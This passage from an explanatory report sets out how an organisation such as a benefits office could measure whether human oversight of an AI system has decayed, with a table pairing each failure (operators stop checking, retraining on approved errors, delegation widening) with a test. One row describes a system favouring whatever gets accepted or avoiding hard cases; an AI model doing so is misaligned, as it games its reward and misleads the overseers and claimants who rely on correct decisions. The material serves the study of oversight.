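Neither method would help the benefits office much. Both deal with outcomes that treatment has changed, while the office's labels are wrong because operators approved them without reading the claims. Statistical correction can't recover the right answers to those claims.

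### Matching the measurement to the part of the loop

For the benefits office, 200 seeds, 400 blind reviews and 500 claims with hidden proposals would take about 157 hours a year, not counting the time to make the seeds and settle disagreements. That is almost half of the 333 hours operators now spend on two-minute approvals. Some of this work also reduces errors, because the blind review finds about 21 wrong decisions to correct, and operators who decide the 500 claims from the file should avoid most of the system's 30 or so errors on them.

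| Part of the loop | Measurement | Pattern to expect | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators stop checking | Seeded errors, repeated through the year | Catch rate falls | New seeds are harder, or the operators are new |
| Wrong approvals enter the record | Blind review of approved cases | Approved cases contain the system's typical errors | Reviewers are wrong, or the rules changed after the decision |
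| The output replaces the operator's judgement | Hiding the output at random | Operators working alone disagree with the system far more often | The output gives operators information they lacked |
| Retraining copies approved errors | Independent test set, with versions trained on approved and on independent labels | The version trained on approved labels does worse, while agreement with the record holds steady | Random variation between training runs, or an outdated test set |
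| Rewards favour whatever gets accepted | Blind review of accepted outputs, and a count of cases the system declines | Acceptance rises but correctness doesn't, or the system avoids hard cases | Users have started giving it different work |
| Approvals justify delegation | Dated register, with the evidence for each change | Permissions widen after high approval rates, without an independent error rate | A separate test or a change in the law was the real reason |
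| People can no longer do the task | Flawed cases decided without the system | Unaided catch rate falls | Only the difficult cases still reach people |

Each row shows only one part of the loop. To show the whole loop, an organisation would have to find that catch rates fell first, then the labels or permissions changed, and then the system's behaviour changed. Ideally, it would also have a comparable office where none of this had happened.

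No organisation appears to have published such a study. Anthropic has come closest for delegation, with a seeded test, figures on growing permissions and the date when a default changed. But the test used paid testers instead of Anthropic's own customers, and Anthropic's account doesn't cover retraining on approvals. Cursor retrains its models on users' reactions every few hours and reports what changed, but not how many wrong suggestions its users accept. The hospital in Toronto followed staff reactions to 100 real alerts and then simulated the retraining. Airports have measured their screeners' catch rates for years, but not with a model that learns from the screeners.

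*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, finds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. Companies may well have measured more than they publish.
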